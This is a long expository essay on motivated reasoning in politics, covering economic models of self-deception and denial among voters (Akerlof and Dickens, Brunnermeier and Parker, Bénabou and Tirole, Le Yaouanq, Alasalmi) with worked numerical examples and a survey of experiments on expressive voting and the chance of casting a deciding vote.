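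Choosing when to stop looking for evidence can produce convenient beliefs even if a person weighs every piece of evidence correctly. Suppose half of all factories are harmful, studies are right 80% of the time, and each citizen reads studies until the reassuring ones outnumber the alarming ones by one. She then stops, believing there is a 20% chance of harm. If the factory is harmless, every citizen eventually reaches that point. If it is harmful, a quarter do, and the rest keep reading until they are practically certain of the harm. Overall, five citizens in eight conclude that their factory is probably safe. Beliefs are still accurate on average, because the other three are almost sure of the danger and are right. But a majority vote counts everyone equally, however confident they are, so the larger number of reassured citizens could affect the result.

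Bias seems to arise mostly while people are first taking in the evidence. In a bargaining experiment that Bénabou reports, pairs of people read the same file on a traffic accident and predicted what the judge had awarded. Their predictions were far apart when they knew beforehand which side they would represent, but much closer when they learned it only after reading. Timing also matters for accuracy motives. Kunda cites experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people made fewer errors when they expected to justify their judgements, but only if they knew this before they saw the information.

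### Hope, loyalty and past choices

The mild opponent might want the factory to be harmless simply because she lives near it and would rather not worry. Striking evidence of this kind of hope comes from research on Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. Oster and colleagues followed 700 people who each had a parent with the gene, and therefore started with a 50% chance of having it. As symptoms appeared, doctors' estimates of the risk rose as high as 99%, but the patients' own estimates stayed close to 40% on average. Fewer than 5% ever took the genetic test. Untested people also made much the same decisions about retirement, money and children as people without the gene, which suggests that they believed the estimates they gave.

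These patients had far more to lose from a mistake than a voter has, and many were in denial anyway. The risk of serious harm doesn't eliminate bias if a person values the comfort of a false belief even more.

Loyalty to a group can explain why somebody would want to believe something frightening, which hope does not easily explain. A campaigner against a factory, for example, might lose her friends if she came to doubt that it was dangerous. Hutmacher and colleagues note that party identity biases Americans' reasoning about guns, the death penalty and climate policy, which have little in common except that the parties disagree about them. In many other countries gun control is not a partisan matter. The rewards of loyalty also come immediately and don't depend on whether the belief is true. Unlike a hopeful patient, who eventually finds out whether she is ill, a loyal partisan may never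 face the consequences of her mistake.

A person might also want to justify a past choice. If she voted for the mayor who left the factory alone, evidence that the factory does harm makes her look foolish. Psychologists call the discomfort she feels *cognitive dissonance*. Festinger thought that it came from any clash between two beliefs, but Kunda argues that people are mainly trying not to see themselves as fools. People change their attitudes only if they acted freely and could have foreseen the harm, and the change disappears if the experimenter gives them another way to feel good about themselves. It also disappears if they have taken a tranquilliser, which is hard to explain if they are only drawing logical conclusions from their behaviour.

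Having something at stake can make people careful about the facts, but it can also bias them when they can't undo a past choice. Someone thinking of buying a house next to the factory wants to know whether the factory is safe, because she can still walk away. Someone who bought a house there last year and can't sell it wants the factory to be safe. Bénabou calls such beliefs "stakes-dependent" and shows that people are more tempted to deny bad news when they have a larger investment they can no longer undo. The owner may then spend more on the house, which makes the bad news even harder to accept.

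The three motives overlap in practice. Some psychologists think they are all forms of a single motive, protecting one's self-image. On this view, even someone who dismisses a health warning about coffee is defending her identity as a coffee drinker. Hutmacher and colleagues consider this plausible but unsettled.

### Workers who ignore danger

Economists have built these motives into models in which people weigh the pleasure of a belief against the harm it does them. An early model, published by George Akerlof and William Dickens in 1982, is about dangerous jobs. Workers take the jobs for the higher wages, as FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) recounts. Because they would then rather not be afraid at work, they may persuade themselves that the job is safe and turn down safety equipment that is worth its price.

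A simplified version shows the trade-off. Let *h* be the true chance of an accident, *A* what an accident would cost the worker, and *s* the price of equipment that prevents it. She will buy the equipment only if she admits the danger, and admitting it costs her *F* in fear. She does better to deny the danger if

F > hA − s

If *h* is 10%, *A* is 100 and *s* is 8, the equipment would save her 2, so she denies the danger if the fear is worse for her than losing 2. Only the danger of going without the equipment limits her self-deception.

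Suppose workers in a dangerous job voted on whether everyone should buy safety equipment. One worker's vote would hardly ever decide the result, so the slightest fear would be enough to make her deny the danger.

Caplan, writing on Econlib, describes these workers as fully rational people who choose to be irrational, and who even foresee their irrationality when they pick a job. This makes the model tidy but rather hard to believe as psychology, because a worker must see the danger clearly to decide to ignore it.

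### Optimal expectations

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, drop the conscious choice. They suppose that people's minds settle, without their knowledge, on whatever beliefs make their lives go best when the pleasure of looking forward counts too. In symbols, the beliefs maximise

W = E[(1/T) Σ Êₜ(U)]

*U* is the person's utility over her whole life, and Êₜ(U) is how good that life looks to her at time *t*, given her own beliefs. The formula averages this over all *T* periods of her life, using the true probabilities (the plain *E*). Optimism makes the future look better until it arrives, but she also acts on her beliefs, so too much optimism makes her future worse.

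A little optimism nearly always makes a person better off. Someone who ought to save 20% of her income loses hardly anything by saving 19%, because small departures from the best choice do little harm, yet she gets the full pleasure of expecting to be richer. As her optimism grows, each further increase does more harm, until the harm outweighs the added pleasure. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people start out optimistic and think harder when they have more to lose. Caplan similarly claims that people are careful about questions on which a mistake would hurt them.

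In their model, people also can't believe the impossible. A woman can be sure that she will win the lottery only if she has a ticket. This hardly restricts what people can believe on most political questions, since there is usually some chance that a policy will work.

The optimists in Brunnermeier and Parker's model choose only their starting beliefs and then update correctly on new evidence. They would give the alarming study its full weight, so Kahan's test would not detect motivated reasoning in them. The model therefore fits badly with the experiments above, in which people found fault with evidence they disliked.

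### Managed memory

*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) presents a model in which people distort the evidence itself. A person receives good or bad news and later learns the truth. In the meantime, she can take bad news seriously, forget it, or explain it away. Denial is worth it if the comfort is greater than the mental effort plus the expected harm from acting on a mistake. The comfort lasts until she learns the truth, which may take a very long time for a belief about trade or policing. Bénabou agrees with Caplan that political views are easy to distort because each voter's errors do her so little harm.

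What makes this model unusual is that people may know what they are like. Let *g* be the chance that the news is good, *a* the share of bad news that a person admits to herself, and *v* how aware she is of her own habits, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. If she has no bad news in mind, the probability she gives to things being good is

g / (g + v(1 − g)(1 − a))

If *g* is 50%, someone who denies all bad news and doesn't know it (*a* = 0, *v* = 0) is certain that all is well. Someone who denies just as much but knows it (*v* = 1) can't tell whether she got good news or suppressed bad news, so she stays at 50%. If she admitted half of the bad news (*a* = 0.5), she could be 67% confident that all is well.

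Self-doubt therefore limits how much comfort she can get from denial. After bad news, denial still raises the self-aware person's hope from 0% to 50%, but it also keeps her from fully trusting good news, which would otherwise have raised her hope to 100%. Over a lifetime of good and bad news she gains no extra hope on average, and her mistakes still harm her. An act of denial can do more harm to people who are usually honest with themselves, because they trust the resulting belief and act on it boldly. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that the same person could settle into honesty or habitual denial, and that either habit could sustain itself.

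The evidence that people forget disagreeable information is fairly weak, but Bénabou and Tirole say that memory in the model need not be taken literally, because ignoring or misreading a study has the same effect on belief as forgetting it. Le Yaouanq's voters handle bad news in much the same way.

### A numerical illustration

None of these papers contains the following illustration, which uses made-up numbers to show how the chance of deciding the outcome could affect a belief. Let *t* be the true probability that the factory is harmless, and *q* the probability that a citizen believes. Her belief gives her pleasure *bq*, and it costs her

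(dK + c)(q − t)²

Here *d* is the chance that her own choice decides what happens, *K* is the cost of acting on an error, and *c* is the mental cost of self-deception, which she pays whether or not her choice matters. Raising *q* slightly adds *b* to her pleasure and 2(dK + c)(q − t) to her costs, per unit of belief. She does best where the two are equal, which gives

q = t + b / (2(dK + c))

Suppose *t* is 0.5, *b* is 10, *K* is 100 and *c* is 15. If she runs the town alone, *d* is 1 and her belief is 0.54. If she is one voter among millions, *d* is close to 0 and her belief is 0.83. She is slightly too optimistic even when she decides alone, because the first percentage point of optimism gives her 0.1 in pleasure and loses her only about 0.01.

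For the ordinary voter, only *c*, the mental cost of self-deception, limits the bias. If *c* were 10 instead of 15, she would be certain that the factory was harmless. *c* represents Kunda's point that people need a plausible case for what they want to believe, and it is much harder to measure than the chance of a tied election.

The formula can also include an altruistic voter who values a stranger's dollar at 1% of her own. If 300 million strangers would each lose as much as she would, her *K* is 3 million times larger than if she counted only her own loss.

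| Chance of deciding | Belief if she counts only her own loss | Belief if she counts strangers at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 60 million | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.83 |

A selfish voter should be equally biased in New Hampshire and California, but an altruistic voter should be nearly unbiased in New Hampshire in a close year and about as biased as everyone else in California.

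The example assumes that the harm from an error rises smoothly with the size of the error. But a vote is a choice between two options, so a small error usually changes nothing and a slightly larger one can switch the vote. The example also assumes that some part of the citizen's mind keeps track of the truth.

Above all, it assumes that people respond to *d*. They needn't calculate it, but they must become more careful when their choice matters more. Hutmacher and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards for accuracy reduced bias somewhat. Kunda suspected that the opposite could also happen, because people may work harder to justify what they want to believe when being wrong would have serious consequences for them. Cowen's argument about pride suggests the same, since it implies that *b* rises with *d*. If *b* rose from 10 to about 77 when the citizen decided alone, she would be just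 as biased as when she had one vote among millions.

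## How can voters with the same evidence reach opposite factual beliefs?

A person can keep bad news from herself by managing her memory. Le Yaouanq models an electorate of such people who all receive the same bad news, and works out which of them will admit it. They all start with the same prior belief and see the same study, so any disagreement about the facts must come from their preferences.

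### One study, many tastes

This section reuses the factory town example, with payoffs in units five times as large. Leaving the factory alone now gives each citizen a payoff of 2 if the emissions are harmless and −2 if they are harmful. Regulation still gives everyone zero. A citizen also gains her taste, *v*, when the town leaves the factory alone, whether or not the emissions are harmful. Opponents of regulation have a positive *v* and supporters a negative one. In the new units, the mild opponent's taste of 2 becomes 0.4 and the strong opponent's 8 becomes 1.6.

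Everyone initially thinks there is a 50% chance of harm. A study then either results in a public warning or does not. The study is as reliable as the one in the earlier example, so a warning should raise everyone's estimate to 80%, and no warning should lower it to 20%. Ignoring taste, leaving the factory alone is worth −1.2 on average after a warning and 1.2 without one.

Anyone who has seen a warning can suppress it at a mental cost, *c*, by forgetting the study or finding fault with it, but nobody can invent a warning that never came. Citizens then enjoy or dread the future they expect, and vote. The more of them vote against regulation, the more likely the town is to leave the factory unregulated.

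The electorate is so large that no single vote decides the outcome. If the town wrongly spares a harmful factory, a citizen suffers just as much whether or not she believed the warning. She votes because she enjoys supporting the policy she thinks best, and she enjoys it just as much when she is mistaken. So she gains nothing from being well informed, and only *c* discourages denial. Le Yaouanq accepts that in a small group, where one vote might matter, people would have a further reason to be honest with themselves.

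### The gain from denial

Suppose a citizen is certain that no warning came. She thinks the town will leave the factory alone with probability *f0*. If it does, she gets her taste *v* plus the average common payoff *X0*, and if it doesn't, she gets zero. Her anticipatory utility is therefore f0(v + X0). If she is certain that a warning did come, the corresponding figures are *fL* and *XL*, and her anticipatory utility is fL(v + XL). Subtracting the second from the first gives what she would gain by passing from one state of mind to the other:

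I(v) = v(f0 − fL) + X0 f0 − XL fL

The last two terms are the same for everyone, because everyone would rather look forward to a safe factory than a dangerous one. The first term depends on the voter's taste for regulation. Warnings increase votes for regulation, so *f0* is larger than *fL*, and an opponent who suppresses the warning can also stop expecting the regulation he dislikes. The more he dislikes it, the more he gains from denial. A strong enough supporter of regulation has a negative gain from denial and welcomes the warning.

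She cannot pocket the whole of I(v), because she knows her own habits. Let *a* be the share of warnings she keeps. When she remembers no warning, the chance that there really was none is 1/(2 − a), which is certainty for someone who keeps them all and 50% for someone who keeps none. Suppressing a warning therefore brings her I(v)/(2 − a), and she compares that with *c*. There are three cases:

- If I(v) is no more than c, she keeps every warning.
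- If I(v) is at least 2c, she suppresses every warning.
- In between, she keeps a share a = 2 − I(v)/c.

The middle case follows from her self-knowledge. If she kept every warning, she would completely trust a memory with no warnings in it, and suppressing one would be too tempting. If she suppressed every warning, a blank memory would comfort her too little to be worth the effort. She therefore suppresses warnings at the rate where the comfort just offsets the effort.

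These thresholds assume that a study always reports one way or the other. If studies reported only half the time, a blank memory would be less suspicious, and full denial would start at 1.33c.

### Four citizens and a warning

Suppose the town leaves the factory alone with probability 0.8 after silence and 0.4 after a warning, and that *c* is 1.2. The gain from denial is then 0.4*v* + 1.44. Citizens with a taste of −0.6 or less are honest, and those with a taste of 2.4 or more deny everything.

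| Taste (v) | Gain from denial | Warnings kept | Belief in harm if kept | Belief in harm if suppressed | Vote if kept | Vote if suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.04 | 100% | 80% | n/a | For regulation | n/a |
| 0 | 1.44 | 80% | 80% | 30% | For regulation | Against |
| 2 | 2.24 | 13% | 80% | 48% | Against | Against |
| 3 | 2.64 | 0% | n/a | 50% | n/a | Against |

Among the citizens with tastes of 0, 2 and 3, denial changes only the vote of the moderate, whose taste is 0. When she admits the warning, leaving the factory alone is worth −1.2 to her, and she votes for regulation. One time in five she suppresses the warning, and leaving the factory alone then seems to be worth 0.8, so she votes against regulation. The citizen with a taste of 2 is in denial far more often, but he would vote against regulation even if he accepted the study, since 2 − 1.2 is still positive. The same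 is true of the citizen with a taste of 3. With these figures, denial can switch votes only for tastes between −0.6 and 1.2. This range includes the mild opponent, at 0.4, who suppresses a third of warnings and, when she does, votes against a regulation that she would want if she remembered them.

In a survey of this town, the strongest denial would be among people who would vote the same way without it. To measure the damage denial does, we would have to look at the moderates, who seem fairly sensible.

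The model's prediction is less believable when the study raises no alarm. The supporter of regulation at −1 then lowers her estimate of the chance of harm to 20%, since she knows she would have remembered a warning. The opponent at 3 stays at 50%, because he knows he would have suppressed one. Good news would therefore leave opponents of regulation more worried about the factory than supporters are. This result comes from assuming that people are fully aware of their own tendency to suppress warnings, which forces each person's beliefs to average out to the prior. Le Yaouanq defends the assumption as cautious, because people who were less aware of this tendency would find denial easier. If they were completely unaware of it, the odd result would disappear.

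### How denial spreads

The example held *f0* and *fL* fixed, but both depend on how people vote, which depends on how many of them are in denial. Suppose other citizens' denial raises the chance that the town ignores a warning from 0.4 to 0.6. The moderate now keeps 60% of warnings, down from 80%, and the supporter at −1, who used to be honest, suppresses almost a quarter. They suppress more because admitting the harm brings dread with no prospect of relief if the town will leave a harmful factory running anyway.

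Among people who would want regulation if they accepted the warning, then, one person's denial encourages another's. Economists call such choices *strategic complements*. Among strong opponents of regulation, other people's denial has the opposite effect. The citizen at 3 wants the factory left alone even if it is harmful, so the truth is easier for him to bear when the town ignores warnings, and he starts keeping a tenth of the warnings he receives.

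Le Yaouanq shows that this feedback can lead the moderates in the same town to either honesty or denial. To illustrate his conditions with made-up numbers, suppose 20% of citizens oppose regulation whatever the evidence, and the other 80% are moderates with a taste of 0.1. Studies report only half the time, so the chance of harm is still 40% when no study reports. The chance that the town leaves the factory alone equals the share of citizens who vote against regulation, and *c* is 1. If the moderates are all honest, a warning leads 80% of the town to vote for regulation. A moderate who then suppressed the warning would gain 0.72, which is less than *c*, so she stays honest. If the moderates are all in denial, nobody votes for regulation. A moderate then gains 1.2 from suppressing the warning, which is more than *c*, so she stays in denial.

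Honesty is the more fragile of the two. Once more than about 45% of citizens oppose regulation whatever the evidence, honesty can no longer sustain itself, because the moderates can't expect a warning to produce enough action. Gridlock also makes honesty harder to sustain. If the factory had a 40% chance of escaping regulation even when every citizen voted to regulate it, honesty would already fail with 20% of citizens immovably opposed. Le Yaouanq suggests that this might explain why scepticism about climate change has been so strong in the United States, where many voters dislike government intervention and new policies are hard to enact.

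The suggestion explains how much Americans deny warnings better than it explains why denial differs by party. If gridlock were total, a warning would not affect policy, so *f0* would equal *fL*. The term v(f0 − fL) would then be zero, and supporters of regulation would deny warnings as often as opponents. Partial gridlock also tends to narrow the gap between *f0* and *fL*. But Americans' beliefs about the climate are sharply divided by party, so voters must either think that the evidence still affects policy or have some other reason to disagree.

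Denial could also spread because people rely on one another to judge what is true. In *Rationalizations and political polarization*, Le Yaouanq, Schwardmann and van der Weele model people who make moral and political judgements by intuition and then construct a defence so as to look impartial. In their model, other people's rationalisations weaken their critical judgement, and they learn less about inconvenient truths from what others do. This mechanism doesn't require anyone to forecast a policy.

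### Evidence that points both ways

Suppressing a single warning leaves even the most determined opponent of regulation undecided, so Le Yaouanq adds reassuring studies and assumes that opponents suppress every alarming study while supporters suppress every reassuring one. Each side gives full weight to the studies it likes.

The table gives each reader's belief in harm, starting from 50%. As in the two-futures example, studies report only half the time.

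| Studies published | Unbiased reader | Supporter of regulation | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alarming | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 4 alarming | 99.6% | 99.6% | 84% |
| 1 alarming, 1 reassuring | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 3 alarming, 1 reassuring | 94% | 98% | 46% |

When every study is alarming, both the opponent and the supporter move toward believing the factory is dangerous, but the opponent moves more slowly. He remembers no alarming studies, but because he remembers no reassuring ones either, he infers that the studies were probably alarming. One study on each side is enough to move their beliefs in opposite directions. An unbiased reader would learn nothing from the two studies, while the opponent becomes fairly sure the factory is safe and the supporter fairly sure it is dangerous. Even when alarming studies outnumber reassuring ones by three to one, the opponent still thinks the factory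 is probably safe.

Two groups polarise if the studies favouring each side number more than a certain fraction of all the other studies, including those that found nothing. In this example the fraction is about 29%. A harmful factory produces four alarming studies for every reassuring one in the long run, so the reassuring studies number at most 25% of the others and the opponent eventually learns the truth. Le Yaouanq concludes that partisan disagreement about facts lasts only while both sides have plausible arguments.

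The climate figures don't obviously support that hopeful conclusion. Between 2003 and 2013, as evidence of human influence accumulated, the gap between the shares of American liberals and conservatives who accepted the science grew from 16 percentage points to 39, with conservatives becoming more sceptical and liberals less so. Le Yaouanq argues that the evidence was one-sided but didn't reach the public that way. People greatly underestimate how far climate scientists agree, and several studies found that correcting them increased acceptance, including among conservatives. In a competing model by Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag (1999), people misread evidence that contradicts what they currently think, so they can become certain of something false and stay certain however much evidence arrives.

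The two accounts make different predictions about a citizen whose preferences and opinions conflict. Suppose an opponent of regulation sees an alarming study that raises his belief in the danger to 60%, and then receives one more alarming study and one reassuring one. If people defend the opinion they already hold, he should become more alarmed. In Le Yaouanq's model, his belief falls to 36%, because only his preferences determine which studies he keeps. An experimenter could test this on an unfamiliar topic, before preferences and opinions had time to align.

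A weak point of the polarisation result is its assumption that, with many studies, each side always suppresses those it dislikes, however many there are. In the single-warning model, by contrast, Le Yaouanq derives how often each citizen chooses denial. People would accept the evidence sooner if denying a tenth study were harder than denying the first, and might keep denying it for longer if practice made denial easier.

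### Two parties

The 2018 version of the model uses a formula to convert votes into a probability of regulation. In the 2023 published version, *A model of voting with motivated beliefs*, two parties compete for votes as Downs described. Downs's parties offer similar policies because each moves towards the voter in the middle. When voters are in denial, the parties may instead offer different policies, each appealing to its own group of voters.

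Competition between parties gives denial and policy another way to reinforce each other. What the parties offer affects what voters expect, and therefore how much they gain from suppressing a warning. The number of voters who suppress it then affects which offers win votes. The published version also states conditions on preferences under which beliefs follow the order of the political spectrum. Denial rose with taste across the four citizens in the table, but that isn't guaranteed for every electorate. As in the earlier version, denial is strongest where policy is least likely to respond to the evidence.

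### What a denier thinks his neighbours believe

Much of the partisan disagreement in the model arises because a citizen who suppresses the warning changes his beliefs about the vote as well as the factory. He now thinks that no warning was ever published, so he expects his neighbours to vote as if they had never seen one. This allows an opponent of regulation to stop expecting it.

That is plausible for someone who forgets the news or never takes it in. It is much less plausible for someone who reads the study and decides it is shoddy, as the biased voter did at the start. He knows that his neighbours have read it and many of them believe it, so even if he feels better about the factory, he should still expect regulation with the same probability as anyone else. His gain from denial is then at most (X0 − XL)fL, which doesn't depend on *v*. In the example with four citizens it comes to 0.96,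 less than the cost of 1.2, so nobody would be in denial.

So anticipatory utility produces a partisan gap only if opponents also fool themselves about what other people think. They may well, since people who dismiss a study often assume that most sensible people dismiss it too. But someone who expects to lose the vote and still calls the science a hoax must have another motive, such as loyalty or a wish to justify their politics.

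The model also leaves out altruism. Citizens care only about their own payoff, which no single vote affects. The earlier calculations showed that an altruistic voter in a close election might have a lot to lose by denying a warning, and in a realistic model the voter would weigh that loss against the comfort of denial. Le Yaouanq gives everyone the same *c* in the main model but suggests that a scientific education may lower it, because educated people are better at finding arguments for what they want to believe. This would fit surveys in which educated Americans are more divided about the climate. But if *c* varies between people and researchers can't measure it separately, it could explain almost any pattern.

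Another simplification matters more for the climate than for a factory. In Le Yaouanq's town, regulation makes the emissions irrelevant, so people can accept bad news calmly if they expect the town to act on it. Denter (2024), in *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction*, assumes instead that severe climate change makes everyone worse off even under the best policy. Call this unavoidable loss Δ, and let β be the further loss if the government fails to act. A strict policy that turns out to be unnecessary costs 1. A voter then prefers to believe that climate change is mild if the probability she gives to a strict policy is below

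(β + Δ)/(β + 1)

If β is 2 and Δ is 0.5, the threshold is 83%. A voter who is surer than that of a strict policy would rather believe in severe climate change, because otherwise she would be paying for nothing. The same voter can therefore lean towards alarm or denial, depending on what she expects politicians to do. But if Δ is above 1, the threshold is more than 100%, and every voter wants to disbelieve the warning, however sure she is of a strict policy. All voters in Denter's model have the same policy preferences, so it does little to explain why left and right disagree.

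### Poor voters who expect to be rich

In Le Yaouanq's model, citizens never consider how their beliefs affect policy. *Motivated Prospects of Upward Mobility* (Alasalmi, 2020) compares voters who do with voters who don't. It addresses the old puzzle of why a poor majority doesn't vote to tax the rich more heavily. One answer is that many poor voters expect to become rich. Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok showed in *Social Mobility and Redistribution* (2001) that, under certain patterns of income growth, more than half of voters can correctly expect an above-average income. But Americans expect more upward mobility than Europeans do, while actual mobility seems to be about the same, so correct expectations can't be the whole explanation.

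In Alasalmi's model, each voter learns whether she is likely to be rich or poor. Those likely to be poor can suppress this news, look forward to a higher income, and vote for low taxes. The government divides tax revenue equally. Suppose 40% of voters will earn 60 and the other 60% will earn 10, so the average income is 30. The tax rate will be either 20% or 50%. A poor voter will have 14 to spend under the low tax and 20 under the high one, so the low tax costs her 6.

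How optimistic a voter can be depends on how well she knows herself. The table shows how much people who are likely to be poor expect to spend, on average. All of them are optimistic under the low tax, but the high tax wins only if five in six of them stay realistic.

| | Low tax | High tax |
|---|---|---|
| What a poor voter really has to spend | 14 | 20 |
| What self-aware poor voters expect | 30 | 23.3 |
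| What naive poor voters expect | 54 | 24.2 |

Suppose poor voters value a unit of expected spending half as much as a unit of real spending. Self-aware voters who weigh how their optimism affects taxes find that it would bring them 3.3 in pleasure and a loss of 6, so they stay realistic and the high tax wins. Naive voters gain 14.9 in pleasure and accept the loss. William Minozzi's earlier model had only naive voters, and Alasalmi shows how much its results depended on them. If the choice were between no tax and complete equality, self-aware poor voters could never gain by optimism, because the most they could persuade themselves to expect is an average income, which equality would give them anyway.

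The outcome changes when voters ignore their effect on taxes. Each poor voter then treats the tax rate as given, so optimism appears to have no downside. Everyone becomes optimistic, and the low tax wins. Even counting the pleasure of their hopes, self-aware voters end up 2.7 worse off than if they had coordinated on the high tax, with five in six of them staying realistic. Alasalmi compares this to the underfunding of public goods and connects it to Caplan. It is probably the clearest formal statement of Caplan's argument, because the same people with the same wishes choose well or badly depending only on whether they think their choices affect policy.

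Alasalmi's comparison is less clear-cut than it looks, however, because no individual voter is pivotal in either case. When voters do consider their effect on taxes, they choose their beliefs as if the whole group changed beliefs together, which Alasalmi admits is a demanding assumption. Even then, low taxes can persist when the poor would prefer high ones, because no one can change the result by becoming a realist alone. Poor voters would need a union or a party to coordinate a move from the bad outcome to the good one, and understanding the odds better wouldn't be enough.

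Optimism also carries no mental burden in Alasalmi's model, so the slightest pleasure in hope is enough to make every poor voter optimistic. In Le Yaouanq's model, suppressing the news carries a mental burden, *c*. If *c* outweighed the benefit of suppressing the news, the poor would be realistic even though their votes decided nothing. Voters who are never pivotal can therefore be biased in one model and realistic in another, depending on how hard it is for them to deceive themselves.

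Alasalmi's most surprising prediction is that greater inequality can weaken demand for redistribution. When the rich get richer, the poor find it more attractive to be optimistic about becoming rich themselves. This holds only if average income, and therefore the transfers that taxes pay for, stays the same. If the average rises along with top incomes, the poor also have more to gain from taxing the rich, the two effects cancel, and optimism becomes no more attractive than before.

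Hope may shape people's beliefs without much affecting how they vote on taxes. Moore, Choudhari and Wu (2023), in *Does the Prospect of Upward Mobility Undermine Support for Redistribution?*, used experiments to study Americans' beliefs about their own prospects and found little reason to think that those beliefs reduce support for redistribution. They concluded that ideology matters more than expected prosperity or economic self-interest. This counts against Alasalmi's explanation of low taxes in particular. It also fits poorly with any model in which voters distort the facts mainly to feel better about what will happen to them personally, though Le Yaouanq's *v* can include an ideological dislike of regulation as well as a financial one.

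## Do people vote differently when their vote is unlikely to decide?

In Alasalmi's model, poor voters are realistic when they think their choices affect taxes and optimistic when they don't. Experimenters can test whether real people behave this way by changing the chance that a person's choice counts. Most of these experiments have people choose between money and what they think is moral, and only a few ask them about facts.

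### Charity at a discount

In a 1971 thought experiment by the economist Gordon Tullock, a man who gives $100 to charity loses $100, but if he votes for a tax that takes $100 from everyone and gives it to charity, his vote costs him $100 only if it decides the outcome. A majority might therefore vote for something that none of them would have chosen if the decision were theirs alone, as in Brennan and Lomasky's example of a war.

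*Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) surveys the attempts to test this. One difficulty is that Tullock's two situations differ in more than cost. The tax also takes other people's money and raises far more for the charity. In 1992 John Carter and Stephen Guerette avoided this problem by leaving out the election. Each participant chose whether to give up part of $2 for a charity, and the choice had either a high or a low chance of taking effect. Carter and Guerette found weak support for Tullock's idea, but that support disappeared when they changed the payoffs.

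In 1996, Alastair Fischer ran an experiment with a class of 82 students. He would draw one student at random, and 200 Australian dollars would go either to that student or to a charity. Under one rule, the student's own earlier choice decided who got the money, and under another, the other students' votes did. The class as a whole was not significantly more generous when their own votes couldn't count. The difference was significant only among the 20 students who changed their answers between rules, which is weak evidence because Fischer could identify them only by those answers. Even when a student's own choice counted, the chance of being drawn was just 1 in 82, so choosing the charity had an expected cost of about $2.44.

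Tyran (2004), in *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, gave 220 students about $10 each, asked them to vote on donating everyone's money, and asked how they expected the others to vote. Support rose with the number of yes votes a student expected. If students had supported the proposal because their vote was unlikely to cost them money, support would have been highest among those who were sure it would pass or fail, since their own votes wouldn't change the outcome. Tyran concludes that expectations change how much people enjoy voting for a good cause, not how much it costs them, and people seem to like being on the winning side.

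Generous students may also have assumed that others were generous, in which case their own votes would explain their expectations. Ivo Bischoff and Henrik Egbert reduced this problem in a later experiment by telling 418 people how earlier groups had voted. People were more likely to support charities that had been popular, so they do seem to like being on the winning side. But they were also more likely to vote for a donation when they thought their own vote was less likely to matter, as Tullock would expect.

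### Voters who know the odds

In an ordinary vote, nobody knows exactly how likely a single ballot is to decide the result. Several experimenters therefore draw one voter at random and carry out that person's choice. With five voters, each knows that their vote has a 1 in 5 chance of deciding the result.

An early version of *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2006) used this method with 29 students. In each round, between one and seven people could vote. They got 1.25 if a selfish option won and 1 if a fair option won. Another group, usually the majority, could not vote and got 0.90 if the fair option won and nothing if the selfish one did. Voting cost 0.10 and abstaining was free. If the draw picked someone who had abstained, a coin toss decided the outcome.

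The table shows what three kinds of people should do. The altruist values a fair outcome at an extra 0.75, however it comes about. The expressive voter gets 0.15 from voting for the fair option, whether or not it wins. Both figures are made up for illustration.

| Number of voters | Selfish person | Altruist | Expressive voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selfish option | Fair option | Selfish option |
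| 2 | Abstains | Fair option | Abstains |
| 3 or more | Abstains | Abstains | Fair option |

With three voters, only the expressive voter switches sides. Her chance of winning the extra 0.25 for herself is now too small to outweigh the full 0.15 she still gets for voting fairly.

In the experiment, people cast fewer selfish votes as their chance of deciding the outcome fell, while fair votes didn't change detectably. That suggests some expressive voting, because altruists should have stopped paying to vote when their votes were unlikely to decide the outcome. Altruism alone could explain the results only if voters cared four times as much about some of the other people's payoffs as about their own. However, the estimate for fair votes was so imprecise that they could have fallen almost as much as selfish votes did. The version published in 2009, with 104 participants, also supported the theory,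 although fewer than half of those who voted chose the fair option.

Moses Shayo and Alon Harel tested a much smaller chance of deciding the vote. Their 360 participants voted in groups of six on how to divide $50. Of the voters whose own money was at stake, 29% chose an equal division when they had a 24% chance of deciding, and 40% did when the chance was 0.01%, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Shayo and Harel also offered an option that was worse for the others and no better for the voter, to check whether people became careless when their votes hardly counted.

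The change is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is surprisingly small. When a vote had a 0.01% chance of deciding the outcome, the whole $50 was worth only half a cent in expectation, so voters had almost no financial reason to be selfish. Two observers in each group, who had a vote but no money at stake, chose the equal division at least 75% of the time. If people weighted money by the chance that their vote would decide, the other voters should have behaved much like the observers, but most of them still voted for their own interests.

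Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad found that the chance of deciding the outcome had no effect on what people chose. They put 459 people into groups of nine, gave each person $5, $10 or $15 depending on how they did at rock, paper, scissors, and asked whether to share the money equally. Some groups decided by majority vote. In others, one person decided and the rest said what they would have done. About half of all choices favoured sharing, and people's political views helped predict their choices. But having the power to decide did not make people give more weight to their own money. Those without that power may have imagined they had it, since the question asked them to, but people in the majority votes showed the same pattern.

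Jean-Robert Tyran and Rupert Sausgruber found a similar result in groups of five, where two rich members could vote to give money to a poor one. Rich members who thought they would cast the deciding vote were no less likely to support the transfer than other rich members.

Of the nine studies that Tyran and Wagner count, two clearly support the theory, three support it weakly and four do not. They suspect that the methods partly explain the mixed results. Letting one randomly drawn voter decide makes the chance of deciding obvious, which it rarely is in an election, and puts the whole responsibility on one person. Ordinary majority voting is more realistic, but enlarging the electorate changes the total amount of money involved as well as each voter's chance of deciding.

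### Larger groups and real elections

Later experiments have not settled the question. Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu, in *Counting on My Vote Not Counting*, found that people voted for a charitable donation more often in larger committees and under stricter voting rules, both of which make a single vote less likely to decide the outcome. Their model allows for people who don't think very far ahead about how others will vote.

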